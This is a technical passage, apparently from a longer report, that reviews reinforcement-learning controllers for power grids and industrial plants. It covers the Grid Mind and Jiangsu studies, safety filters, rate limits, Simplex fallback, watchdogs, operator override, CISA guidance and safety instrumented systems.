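Voltage has to stay near its rated value at every bus, a point where lines, generators or customers connect. The usual band is 0.95 to 1.05 times the rated value, or about 328–362 kV on a 345 kV line. Thayer and Overbye (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control*, write that human operators still do most voltage control. Operators change generators' voltage set points, switch capacitors in and out, and adjust the taps that set a transformer's ratio.

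The best-known attempt to automate the task is Grid Mind, from GEIRI North America, a California research institute of the Chinese utility State Grid. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced it on a standard test grid with 14 buses and five generators. The agent read the voltages and picked one of five set points for each generator, which gives 5⁵ or 3,125 possible actions. A neural network estimated Q, the expected total of future rewards, for each action a in a state s. After every step, training corrected the estimate by

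Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one, which combines the reward r just received with the best value available in the next state s′. The constant α sets how much of that difference each update corrects.

At each step, the agent gained 100 points if every bus voltage was in the band, lost 50 if any was outside it, and lost 100 if any was far outside. At the end it also received the average of its step scores, so an agent that fixed the grid in one step earned 200 points and one that needed two steps earned 75. Thayer and Overbye object that this reward ignores progress, because an agent that raises a bus voltage from 0.93 to 0.945 loses the same 50 points as one that does nothing.

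*Grid Mind* (Shi and Wang, June 2019) reported that after 10,000 practice episodes the agent "starts to master" the problem, usually solving it with a single action. Shi and Wang also tested a version that controlled only five neighboring generators on a synthetic 200-bus grid.

Thayer and Overbye reproduced the 14-bus experiment with the same success. With no lines out of service, their agent brought every voltage into the band in all 5,000 test cases, but it used only two of its 3,125 possible actions. The test grid starts with three generators set above 1.05, and at the loads in the experiment no bus falls below 0.95 unless a line is out. Every case therefore began with voltages that were too high, and two fixed groups of set points, which an engineer could have specified by hand, were enough to correct all of them.

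When Thayer and Overbye removed one line at random, success fell to 83.8%. If the first action failed, the agent sometimes repeated it until the episode ended or cycled through the same sequence of actions. They then built harder tests on grids of up to 500 buses, with widely varying loads and generators. They also assigned a separate action to each setting of each generator, so that five generators need 25 actions instead of 3,125. They concluded that learned control did not yet consistently beat conventional methods.

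### The Jiangsu pilot

GEIRI's researchers then took a newer agent to the control center of State Grid's company in Jiangsu, a province in eastern China. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes a prototype that exchanged data every five minutes with the energy management system, the software operators use to watch and control the grid. The agent had to hold voltages and reduce transmission losses without overloading lines. It produced an action in under 20 milliseconds.

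The evidence that the agent's actions were good comes from numerical studies on snapshots of the Jiangsu grid. The agent receives a real state and proposes an action, and a simulator calculates the result. This is a much better test than a 14-bus model because the loads and outages occurred in Jiangsu. But the agent is not known to have controlled any generator, capacitor or transformer, so the pilot counts as advisory at most.

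Shi and Wang designed Grid Mind so that a supervisor verifies each suggested action before anyone carries it out. They expected it to assist operators in the medium term and to become the core of an operating "robot" only in the long term. Five years later, *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Di Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) called practical deployment "nascent".

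### Questions from New England's operator

Most of Shi's co-authors on that paper worked at ISO New England, which runs the grid in six US states, and the experiments address the objections a grid operator would raise. Despite the paper's title, all of the experiments are simulations. The largest uses ISO New England's production model, reduced to about 1,200 buses and 3,400 branches (lines and transformers).

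Operators worry that their grid models are slightly wrong. The team trained agents on models with errors of up to 20% in the lines' impedance, which governs how power divides among them, and tested the agents on the correct model. On the 200-bus grid, the agents still corrected voltages almost as well as agents trained without errors. The errors did more harm to the agents' ability to reduce transmission losses. That makes sense because many combinations of set points keep every bus within its voltage limits, while very few minimize losses.

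Outages absent from training are a harder test. The New England agent was trained on 20 selected outages of one or two elements, then tested on 10 new ones in 5,000 scenarios. It corrected the voltages in one step every time. This result is encouraging and clearly better than that of the reproduced Grid Mind agent. But the researchers chose the 10 outages, and a grid with 3,400 branches has nearly 5.8 million possible pairs of outages. In some of the training and test cases for the original 20, the outage itself removed the violation before the agent acted.

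The paper's most practical result concerns wear on tap changers, which are mechanical. A reward based only on voltage does not discourage unnecessary tap changes. In 10,000 cases on the 200-bus grid, one agent trained with such a reward averaged 16.2 tap changes per case, by calculation from the published counts. A comparable agent that also received a bonus for each piece of equipment left unchanged averaged 10.6. The first reward omitted the need to limit wear, which every operator takes for granted, much as BCOOLER's facility managers had never written down all their limits.

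### Switching lines

Power divides among parallel paths according to their impedance, regardless of how much each can carry. Suppose 300 MW has to get from A to C, either directly or through B, and all three lines have equal impedance. The route through B has twice the impedance of the direct line, so 200 MW flows directly and 100 MW goes through B. If the direct line can carry only 180 MW, it is overloaded. If the other two can each carry 320 MW, an operator can open the direct line and send all 300 MW through B. This costs almost nothing because no power station has to change its output.

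Useful changes to a grid's topology are hard to find. Operators can open a line, or split a substation by dividing its connections between two busbars (the heavy conductors where lines meet). A substation with 10 connections can be divided in 2⁹, or 512, ways. Ten such substations together have about 10²⁷ arrangements, most of them useless or dangerous.

In 2019 the French transmission operator RTE began a series of competitions on this problem called Learning to Run a Power Network. Entrants submit agents that must keep a simulated grid running as demand changes and lines fail. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) surveys the methods, including a competition winner built on a "semi-Markov afterstate actor-critic". An afterstate is the state of the grid just after switching and before demand changes again. Many different switching sequences lead to the same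 grid arrangement, so an agent has less to learn if it estimates the value of each arrangement instead of each sequence. "Semi-Markov" means that the time between decisions can vary, so the agent can leave the grid alone while nothing is wrong.

The competitions gave researchers a common test, which industrial control mostly lacks. But the agents ran a simulated grid, where a blackout only lowered their score. A high rank shows that an agent handled that simulator's problems better than its rivals did, but not how often it would fail on the French grid.

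The nearest thing to closed-loop topology control on real equipment is a more recent case at much lower voltages. Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports that an agent trained with reinforcement learning helps run the distribution grid of Xinchang County in eastern China. On June 12, 2026, solar output surged and power began to flow backward through the local grid. The agent ordered hydropower units to stop and changed how two 35 kV lines and three 10 kV lines were operating, which ended the reverse flow.

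Xinhua describes the response as instant and automatic, so presumably nobody approved each command. The state news agency was relaying the utility's account, which mentions neither limits on the agent nor an override. The utility credits the pilot with a rise of about 32% in local use of renewable energy over the year before, but sunnier weather, new customers or more solar panels could have caused part of that. Stopping hydropower to make room for solar saves energy only if the reservoir can hold the water. Still, the agent operated real equipment, and a mistake would have affected only part of one county, which makes a distribution grid a sensible place to start.

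### Shedding load in an emergency

A short circuit pulls down the voltage nearby. Air-conditioner motors may then stall, and stalled motors draw so much current that the voltage can stay low after the fault is gone. Disconnecting some customers lets the voltage recover. Conventional relays do this by fixed rules, such as cutting off a set block of customers if the voltage stays below a threshold for a set time. A controller that chose where and how much to disconnect for each fault might cut off fewer customers.

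In its HADREC project, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, uses deep reinforcement learning for real-time emergency control. Thayer and Overbye summarize an early study of the same kind. One agent learned to disconnect as little demand as possible while keeping the voltage above a recovery curve, the minimum allowed at each moment after a fault. Another learned to switch on a generator brake, a large resistor that absorbs a generator's surplus energy after a fault so that the machine does not speed up and fall out of step with the others. Thayer and Overbye call the results promising, but report that the test grids had 10 and 14 buses. As far as is known, no published work from the project has involved disconnecting a real customer.

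An agent for emergency load shedding cannot start by only giving advice, as the controller at Yokkaichi did, because nobody can review a decision that has to take effect within a second. An operator could run the agent in the background and compare its choices with what the relays did, but faults severe enough to need load shedding are rare, and years might pass without a useful comparison. It may be more workable to have the agent prepare plans in advance for a list of faults, which engineers could check and fixed logic could carry out.

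### Harder to hand over than a cooling plant

A chiller plant reacts slowly enough for a fallback controller to take over after a poor choice. A grid allows very little time for this, because a generator can fall out of step within about a second of a fault. Faster computing alone does not solve the problem. The Jiangsu agent needed 20 milliseconds to decide, but its data came only every five minutes.

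A cooling plant also has one owner, but on the grid one company's staff often depend on another's to complete a task, as Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) found in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*. Suppose the voltage at the border between two operators is 0.94 per unit, and each operator has a controller trained on its own grid. Each controller raises its generators' set points enough to add 0.06. The voltage rises to 1.06, above the limit, and both controllers start to lower it. Either controller would have worked alone. To catch this problem before deployment, the operators would have to train, or at least test, their controllers together, which means sharing detailed models of their grids.

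The records also contain almost no examples of the grid states that matter most, and no operator would cause those states to collect data. The demand forecasts before Winter Storm Elliott relied on records with the same gap. Ordinary conditions are changing too. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes new data centers and cryptocurrency mines whose demand can change rapidly, drop suddenly or oscillate.

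One argument for learned control is that the equations of power flow are well established, so a grid simulator starts from better physics than Luo and colleagues had for their chillers. Another is that an agent can get more practice than a person. Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that an operator may never perform some of the most consequential tasks in a whole career. An agent can rehearse those tasks thousands of times in simulation. Whether that rehearsal is more useful than a person's judgment depends on how well the simulator reproduces a grid under extreme stress, where its accuracy is hardest to check.

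### What protective relays contain

A protective relay measures the current and voltage at one place and opens a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a fault. It needs no command from the control center, so it acts regardless of a learned controller's commands. If a controller overloads a line, a relay can disconnect the line before it is damaged.

That protects the line, but customers can still lose power. After an operator or a controller opens the direct line in the example above, all 300 MW reaches C through B. If lightning then strikes the line from B to C, its relay correctly disconnects it and C loses power. The mistake was to choose an arrangement with no spare path, and relays don't measure whether a spare path exists. In a more tightly connected grid, the lost line's power would move onto other lines, whose relays might disconnect them in turn, spreading the outage while protecting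 the equipment.

Operators use the N-1 test to check whether the grid would survive the loss of any single element. Software can run the test on each proposed action before anyone carries it out. The test is only as accurate as the grid model it uses, and it does not cover two failures at once.

A topology controller can also make protective relays less reliable. A common type, the distance relay, divides voltage by current to estimate how far away a fault is, and trips if the fault is within its zone. Engineers calculate the zone for the grid arrangements they expect. In an unplanned arrangement, current from other lines can make a fault look nearer or farther than it is. The relay may then disconnect a healthy line or wait too long to disconnect a faulty one. Operators who rely on relays to contain such a controller would have to restrict it to arrangements for which engineers have checked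 the settings.

Learned models already have a small role in protective relays. PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), from a committee of the engineering association IEEE, lists a neural network that detects secondary arcs among the existing applications. When a relay opens one of a line's three conductors to clear a fault, the other two can sustain a weak arc at the fault. If the breaker recloses before the arc is out, the fault returns. A network that times the reclosing acts without human approval, but it only detects whether the arc on one line is out. The same report lists wide-area control by reinforcement learning as an emerging application.

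### Assistants in the control room

Language models are entering grid operation in an advisory role. According to *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), the United States has about 140 primary and backup transmission control centers, and a major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms in one of them. Choi and colleagues, most of them at the national laboratory NREL, present an assistant called eGridGPT that would work with a digital twin, a running simulation of the grid, to help operators connect alarms with possible actions. Staff of several grid operators contributed to the report, but it is a research proposal, and the assistant is not known to be in regular use in any operator's control room. ERCOT also describes machine learning in real-time operation as a source of insights and recommendations for its operators.

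An assistant that only writes text can still cause a wrong action if an operator has no time to check its answer. Choi and colleagues list hallucination, a confident but false output, among the risks, and call for rigorous testing and human oversight. Even a true summary of a thousand alarms can mislead, because it has to simplify. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), slides from the same laboratory under its new name, include a "reluctance to simplify" among the habits of reliable operation.

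Choi and colleagues also suggest that generative AI makes utilities less dependent on AI experts, which seems optimistic. PJM gave up an accurate forecasting model because it lacked staff, and free-form advice is harder to evaluate than a forecast that can be checked an hour later.

A November 2024 NERC white paper on AI in real-time operations discusses human oversight, explanation and validation. Grid Mind illustrates why an operator would need explanation as well as validation, because the reproduced agent passed 5,000 new cases without an error and only an examination of its actions revealed how little it had learned. Cassiadoro and colleagues write that control-room staff accept a new tool only if, among other things, they can take manual control when it malfunctions.

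White papers do not bind grid operators, and NERC is not known to have issued a successor. Its May 2026 guideline, which Texas RE describes, is also voluntary, and it covers data centers as customers but does not address AI as a controller. NERC's standards, however, are binding. One of them, PER-005, requires each operator to list the real-time tasks that affect reliability and to confirm through training that its staff can perform all of them. An operator that handed voltage control to a learned agent would presumably still have to keep staff trained to do it by hand.

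## Limits on actions, fallback control and operator override

Control-room staff want to be able to take over by hand when a learned controller malfunctions. In most plants, that override is the last of several safeguards between the controller's output and the equipment. A command's size and rate of change are limited first, and sometimes a filter replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. Other checks detect unfamiliar inputs and lost communication, either of which can trigger a switch to a conventional controller. Google's eight safety mechanisms for its cooling plants included most of these.

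### Range and rate limits

A range limit keeps each command between two fixed values, and a rate limit caps the change from one command to the next. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, use both in a learned controller for hotel air conditioning. Every five minutes it proposes an opening for each chilled-water valve, and the software calculates

new = clip(old + clip(proposed − old, −10, 10), 0, 100)

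where clip(v, a, b) moves v to the nearest value between a and b. If the valve is 70% open and the controller proposes 20%, the new command is 60%. The old value is the last command the valve carried out, whoever gave it, so the learned controller also starts gently when it takes over from something else.

The limit slows good commands as much as bad ones. Fully opening a closed valve takes at least ten five-minute cycles. The controller has run only in shadow mode, logging its proposals while the existing controls operate the valves, so nobody knows yet whether that delay matters.

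During a field test in a house, a fixed rule barred the learned heating controller from setting the thermostat below 17°C. According to *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), this ensured that the house never became dangerously cold, whatever the controller did. The rule limits the thermostat setting, not the room temperature, so it protects the house only while the heating works.

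Limiting each command also doesn't limit the combined effect of a series of commands. The three-meter tank described earlier has a setpoint of two meters, an alarm at 2.4 and an interlock at 2.6. Suppose that a learned controller commands its valve once a minute, that a fully open valve adds 10 cm a minute, and that the process draws off 3 cm a minute, so that a 30% opening holds the level steady. (All the figures for the tank are invented.) If the controller opens the valve by another 10 percentage points every minute, it stays within a 10-point rate limit and a range of 0–100%. Yet the level passes the alarm in the ninth minute and, with nothing else to stop it, the tank overflows in the 18th. A range of 0–40% would delay the overflow to 100 minutes, but the valve could then not keep up with a draw of more than 4 cm a minute.

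### The nearest safe command

A safety filter uses a model of the plant to check where a command leads. If x is the present state, u₀ the proposed command and f(x, u) the state that the model predicts for the next step, the filter finds the command u that minimizes

‖u − u₀‖² subject to f(x, u) ∈ S

where S is a set of safe states. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, point out that such a filter is independent of the controller. An engineer can put the same one behind a neural network or a PID loop.

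For the tank, let x be the level in meters, u the valve opening from 0 to 1, and S every level up to 2.4 meters. The model is f(x, u) = x + 0.10u − 0.03. At a level of 2.35 meters the filter works like this:

| Proposed opening | Predicted level | Filter's command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2.38 m | 60% |
| 80% | 2.40 m | 80% |
| 100% | 2.42 m | 80% |

The last row comes from solving 2.35 + 0.10u − 0.03 = 2.40, which gives u = 0.8.

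This filter does nothing until the last moment. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, who work at the engineering company Bosch, add a constant s between 0 and 1 that makes it act earlier. If h is the margin that remains before the limit, they require

h(next) ≥ (1 − s)·h(now)

At 2.35 meters, the tank's margin is 5 cm. With s = 1, the filter lets the controller use all of it in one step, as in the table. With s = 0.2, at least 4 cm must remain after the step, so the filter cuts the proposed valve opening from 100% to 40%. The drawback is that this setting starts to restrict a fully open valve at 2.05 meters instead of 2.33.

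### Safe now, out of options later

The one-step filter relies on the valve being able to close as fast as necessary. Suppose the valve can move only 10 percentage points a minute, and the filter has just brought it from 90% to 80%, which takes the level to exactly 2.40 meters. The smallest opening available for the next minute is 70%, which would raise the level to 2.44 meters, so no available command passes the filter. Even if the valve closes as fast as it can, the level peaks at 2.50 meters.

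Schoellig and colleagues explain that a plant can be within its limits but already unable to stay there. S must therefore be an invariant set, meaning that from every state in S, some permitted command keeps the plant in S. For the slow valve, the state must include the valve's position as well as the level. A command of 90% is then safe only up to a level of 2.19 meters, because the level will rise by 21 cm before the valve has closed to 30%.

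The largest invariant set takes a lot of computation to find. A grid with 100 values for each of the tank's two state variables has 10,000 points, but the same grid for BCOOLER's 50 readings would have 10¹⁰⁰. A predictive safety filter avoids the grid by searching for a sequence of commands whose first command is as close as possible to the proposed one. The sequence must keep every predicted step within the limits and end in a small region where a simple controller can keep the plant safe. Like MPC, the filter applies only the first command and then plans again.

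*Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) notes that near a limit, the filter may reject every possible command. Designers then need a second rule. The filter could accept the command with the smallest violation, which for the slow valve is 70%, or it could hand over to another controller, as BCOOLER did when its constraints ruled out every action.

### Wrong models and wrong sensors

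The filter's guarantee covers only the state that the model predicts. Suppose the valve can again move freely, but when fully open it adds 12 cm a minute instead of the 10 cm in the model. The 80% command that should have brought the level to 2.40 meters brings it to about 2.42. New measurements reduce the error, because the filter closes the valve further when the measured level is above the limit. If the controller keeps proposing 100%, the level settles about half a centimeter too high.

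A sensor error does more harm because this correction depends on the sensor's reading. If the sensor reads 10 cm low, the filter lets the true level reach 2.50 meters and stay there. If the sensor sticks at 2.25 meters, the filter allows a fully open valve every minute. The level then rises 7 cm a minute until a system with its own sensor, such as the safety instrumented system (SIS), intervenes.

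Designers can tighten the limit to allow for errors, as in the robust filters that Schoellig and colleagues describe. If the model's prediction may be wrong by 2 cm and the sensor by 5 cm, the filter could keep the predicted level below 2.33 meters. The guarantee then holds for any error within the assumed bounds, but a stuck sensor can be wrong by any amount, so its error may exceed them.

Adding a filter to a finished controller can also make it perform worse. In the experiments in *FAITH* (2026), a policy earned less reward when its training did not account for the filter's corrections. Safety also fell slightly, possibly because the policy proposed unsafe actions more often. Ali and colleagues partly address this by training on the command the valve actually carried out.

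### Filters on real equipment

Wabersich and colleagues tested their filter on an electric motor turning at 1,000 revolutions per minute. They suddenly changed the requested voltages, and the filter had to keep the motor's currents within limits while making a new decision every 150 microseconds. To meet this deadline, they solved the optimization in advance for every possible situation, which gave 127 regions with a simple formula for each. While the motor ran, the filter only had to find the right region and apply its formula, which takes at most 28 microseconds. Lower values of s made the filter intervene earlier and more smoothly, as intended.

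The experiment shows that an exact filter can be fast enough for real hardware. But the motor's model had only two state variables, and the filter was correcting a simple voltage step, not the output of a learned controller. The team tested recovery from an unsafe state only in simulation, because another control loop kept the real motor within its limits.

*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reports a test in which a person tried to race a car around an oval track while a learned filter corrected the driving. The filter changed the steering by up to 0.6 radians (34 degrees) and slowed the car before a turn instead of waiting until it reached the edge. The car stayed on the track. The evidence that it would have left the track without the filter comes from replaying the driver's inputs in a simulation, so it depends on the vehicle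 model.

Research on systems closer to industrial plants is still done in simulation. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a filter on a standard benchmark of four connected tanks, using commands from an ordinary controller with random noise added. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026), a filter ensured that a learned heating controller met every request to adjust its electricity use during a simulated month, which the controller alone could not guarantee. Neither result shows how a filter performs when thermometers give conflicting readings, a problem Luo and colleagues found in real chiller plants.

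### Unfamiliar inputs

A filter may approve a command that is safe but pointless because the controller is operating in conditions absent from its training data. An input monitor tries to detect such conditions. The simplest kind checks whether each reading lies within the range of the training data, but this misses new combinations. For example, a cooling controller's training data may include outdoor temperatures up to 35°C and server loads up to 90%, but never both at once. A better monitor measures how far the whole set of readings is from the nearest training records, though someone has to set the threshold. BCOOLER's uncertainty filter did something similar indirectly, by measuring how much its ten networks disagreed.

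The hotel system has five checks, called gates, between a raw reading and the model that forecasts temperatures. They handle missing values, clip readings to plausible ranges, reject infinite or undefined numbers, limit how much the model can learn from one cycle, and reject entire faulty cycles. A single bad reading can therefore change the model only slightly, and Ali and colleagues argue that the next good reading corrects the error. But a drifting sensor produces many bad readings in a row. With one update every five minutes, a thermometer that reads 2°C low for a month gives the model more than 8,000 updates biased in the same direction.

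Clipping can also hide unusual conditions that a monitor should report. The software limits all readings except temperatures to a set number of standard deviations from their average. If humidity reaches a record high, the model receives a lower, more typical value and makes an ordinary forecast. The gates protect the model from bad data, but they don't return the plant to conventional control when conditions are new. No published account of a working installation describes a monitor that does this either.

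### Lost communication

A watchdog is a timer that acts when an expected signal fails to arrive. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) describes commands with an expiry time. If no new command arrives, the device at the equipment starts a preset fallback by the time the last command expires. A controller that sends a setpoint every five minutes might set each one to expire after six. The timer has to be at the plant because a program in a distant data center can't act on equipment if the connection fails.

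The right fallback depends on the equipment and its current state. If contact with the controller is lost, a tank's inlet valve should probably close, while a valve that supplies cold water to a server hall should probably open or stay where it is.

*Doberman* (2026), a control system for laboratory experiments, has two such checks. A central program regularly sends a message to each of the other programs and tries to restart any that don't reply. It also updates a file on a computer in another building, where a small program raises an alarm if the updates stop. This second check covers failure of the central program or its power supply.

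A watchdog timer detects when a controller stops sending commands, but it doesn't check whether the commands are good. It therefore misses a controller that has frozen internally but keeps resending its last output. A watchdog running on the same computer as the controller may also fail with it. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* warns that a power loss, an operating system crash or a memory shortage can affect both processes on a shared computer. In the hotels, one small computer per site runs the learned controller, its rate limit and the program that sends commands to the building. If it loses power, all three stop, and the existing building controls have to run without them.

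### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, a design for this handover, was already about 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) described it as an architecture for process control. It combines an advanced controller that nobody has fully verified with a simpler, verified baseline controller. A decision module, also verified, chooses which of them commands the plant. The design suits neural networks because the safety proof doesn't have to cover the advanced controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still builds on Simplex, since complete verification of realistic learned systems remains out of reach.

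The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller while that controller can still recover. If the tank's baseline controller closes the slow valve by 10 percentage points a minute and the valve is 90% open, the module can leave the advanced controller in charge up to 2.19 meters. At 2.20 meters it has to switch, although the level is still 20 cm below the alarm and nothing on the operator's screen looks wrong.

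The primary controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which takes over from a fighter pilot who is about to hit the ground. Its safety controller is a predefined maneuver that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains that in the original Simplex design, the baseline controller stays in charge permanently once it has taken over. Newer versions, including theirs, can switch back. If the conditions for switching were the same in both directions, the two controllers could alternate every few minutes. Ali and colleagues use a different threshold for each direction. Their controller may leave shadow mode after at least five hours with a predicted violation rate below 40%, or when an operator promotes it, and it returns to shadow mode automatically if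 the measured rate reaches 60%. The 60% threshold is lenient, because if a violation means a room outside its comfort limits, the controller could leave rooms too warm more than half the time without triggering the switch.

Few plants could prove that their fallback is safe in the sense Simplex requires. Trane's rules took over whenever BCOOLER failed, but they sometimes broke the plant's limits themselves. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes an alternative that checks the baseline controller's commands during operation instead of verifying the controller beforehand. In one case study, the system provably prevented collisions between F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

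If the integral term of a fallback PID controller keeps growing while another controller runs the plant, its first command after the handover may be badly wrong. Engineers usually avoid this by making the idle PID controller track the active controller's commands, so that it starts from the valve's actual position.

### How much time an operator has

At Yokkaichi the fallback was a person. Whether an override of that kind works depends on how quickly the process gets into trouble.

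Suppose, with invented numbers, that a server hall is at 24°C and has a limit of 32°C. A wrong command slows the fans, and the air begins to warm by 1°C a minute, so the limit is eight minutes away. A controller that decides every five minutes may get only one more decision in that time, and if the controller caused the problem, that decision may be wrong too. An operator might respond like this:

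| Minute | Air temperature | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 24°C | The fans slow down |
| 3 | 27°C | The alarm sounds |
| 4 | 28°C | The operator opens the right screen |
| 6 | 30°C | The operator finds the cause |
| 7 | 31°C | The operator switches to the fallback controller |
| 9 | 33°C | The fans are back at speed and the temperature stops rising |

The operator made no mistake and the override worked, but the hall still exceeded its limit. An alarm at 25°C would have saved two minutes and kept the peak to 31°C. It would also have caused more false alarms, which CISA warns distract operators and can lead to further errors. A fixed rule that automatically restored the fans at 27°C would have stopped the rise at 29°C. If the hall had warmed by only 0.1°C a minute, the operator would have had 80 minutes, enough to investigate and call for help.

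A cooling failure can disrupt operations even after hours of warning. In November 2025, a cooling failure at a data center near Chicago halted trading at CME, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) reports that CyrusOne, which runs the site, first told clients of emerging problems at 4:19 a.m. Central on November 27. CME announced the halt by email at 8:41 p.m., more than 16 hours later (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025). Engineers restarted several chillers and brought in temporary cooling equipment (Rigzone, *CME Futures Outage Disrupts Trading*, 2025).

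A fallback is of little use while the people in charge of it expect the fault to clear by itself. The CME data center outage illustrates this, although no learned controller figures in these accounts of it. In Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, CyrusOne says that staff and contractors did not follow the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, which overloaded the cooling system. CME didn't switch to its backup site in the New York area because its information pointed to a brief outage, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Insurance Journal (2025). Its markets stayed down for more than 10 hours.

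### Operators who mostly watch

CISA warns that people who rely on AI pay less attention to the plant, may miss a danger the AI also missed, and can lose the skill of running equipment by hand. The guidance cites no study of how quickly this happens. The concern is much older than learned controllers. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper on process plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who only monitors an automated process gradually becomes an inexperienced one, and then has to take over when conditions are unusual and skill matters most.

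A good automatic controller can hide a developing fault. Suppose a heat exchanger in a cooling plant slowly clogs. The controller opens the water valve a little further each day, and the temperature stays on target. The operator sees nothing wrong until the valve is fully open and the temperature starts to climb, and by then no cooling is left in reserve. An alarm on the valve's position would have warned the operator days earlier.

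Operators may also hesitate to intervene. At Yokkaichi, operators who had run the column by hand until shortly before phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI. An operator who has watched the same controller for four years, and has seen its odd movements turn out well every time, has more reason to wait before stopping it.

Running the fallback controller regularly is the obvious way to catch hidden faults in it. The BCOOLER trial did this unintentionally, because it ran the old rules every other day and a fault in them would not have stayed hidden for months. A plant that runs its learned controller all year gets no such test unless it schedules one, and it loses the energy saving on each day it uses the fallback.

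### The December 2025 guidance

CISA and its partners, including Australia's cyber agency, published their guidance on security and physical safety on December 3, 2025. The guidance states that people are ultimately responsible for physical safety and that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for industrial equipment.

For systems that only advise, the agencies suggest sending recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. Where AI actively updates the control logic, they ask for points at which a person intervenes, triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from a different sensor or a change in the plant's state. They also recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, including what they can see, hear or feel at the machine. In the case of the tank with the stuck sensor, for example, someone looking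 at the tank could find the error that made the filter fail.

To catch drift, owners should log the system's inputs and outputs, set safe operating bounds that reveal changes in its behavior, and regularly update the model and revalidate it in simulation before returning it to service. For fail-safe operation, the guidance asks owners to set thresholds for returning to conventional control. Owners should also add the AI's possible failures, and ways to bypass or replace it, to their existing safety and incident procedures.

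The agencies leave the owner to decide how large a drift should trigger the fallback, how many minutes an operator needs, and how often staff should run the plant by hand. They also don't require the fallback to have its own sensors or computer. The lack of numbers is partly unavoidable, because it would be hard to set ones that suited both a chiller plant and a gas plant. But the guidance could have shown owners how to work them out. Both of its worked examples concern software that predicts when machines need maintenance, and one of these systems has only read access to the plant's data. Neither example covers a controller that keeps operating equipment while the operator is still reading an alarm.

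The guidance is voluntary. The agencies note that international technical standards for AI mostly address ordinary computer systems, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards that industrial plants require. An owner who wants to put a learned controller in closed loop therefore has to choose the thresholds and find out, preferably in a test, whether the operator or the fallback can act before the plant reaches its limit.

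## Safety instrumented systems: shutdown independent of the controller

When neither a fallback controller nor an operator acts in time, a process plant depends on its safety instrumented system (SIS), which shuts the process down regardless of the controller's commands. Engineers decide how reliable the SIS must be partly by estimating how often the plant will need it, and a learned controller can make that estimate wrong even if the SIS itself is unchanged.

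### One function on a pressure vessel

A safety instrumented system (SIS) carries out one or more safety functions, each of which protects against a particular hazard. A slide from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU, 2024) shows a function that protects a pressure vessel with pressure sensors, a programmable safety controller and a shutdown valve.

Suppose gas enters such a vessel through a feed pipe. (All the figures for the vessel are invented.) It normally runs at 10 bar, an alarm sounds at 12 bar, and the vessel can withstand 16. The SIS acts at 14 bar:

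1. Three sensors that serve only the SIS measure the pressure.
2. The safety controller compares each reading with 14 bar. If at least two readings are higher, it cuts the power to the shutdown valve in the feed pipe.
3. The valve needs power to stay open, so a spring closes it and gas stops entering.

Because the logic requires two readings out of three, one faulty sensor can neither prevent a shutdown nor cause one. The valve is safe when closed, and a power failure or a cut cable also closes it, which causes an unnecessary shutdown. Protective-system rules reproduced on the Czech product-information site nlfnorm.cz allow only this arrangement, in which removing the power produces the safe state.

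Some plants cannot be made safe by an action as simple as closing a valve. In a server hall, stopping the cooling makes overheating worse, and shutting down the servers causes the outage that the owner wanted to avoid.

A valve that has stood open for a year may have stuck, and normal operation won't reveal it. HSE therefore tells its inspectors to look for periodic tests that uncover dangerous hidden faults. In a proof test of the vessel's SIS, technicians simulate high pressure and check that the valve closes fully and fast enough.

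The interval between tests largely determines the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function doesn't work when the plant needs it. A fault that starts at a random moment stays hidden for half the interval on average, so

PFD ≈ λ·T/2

where λ is the rate of dangerous hidden faults and T is the time between tests. With one such fault every 50 years and a test every year, the PFD is 0.02 × 1/2, or 0.01.

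### What IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 require

Two international standards govern this work. IEC 61508, first published in 1998, covers electronic safety systems in general, and manufacturers use it to certify their products. IEC 61511 applies the same principles to the process industry and is written for plant owners and their engineering contractors. HSE treats the British edition of IEC 61511 as relevant good practice.

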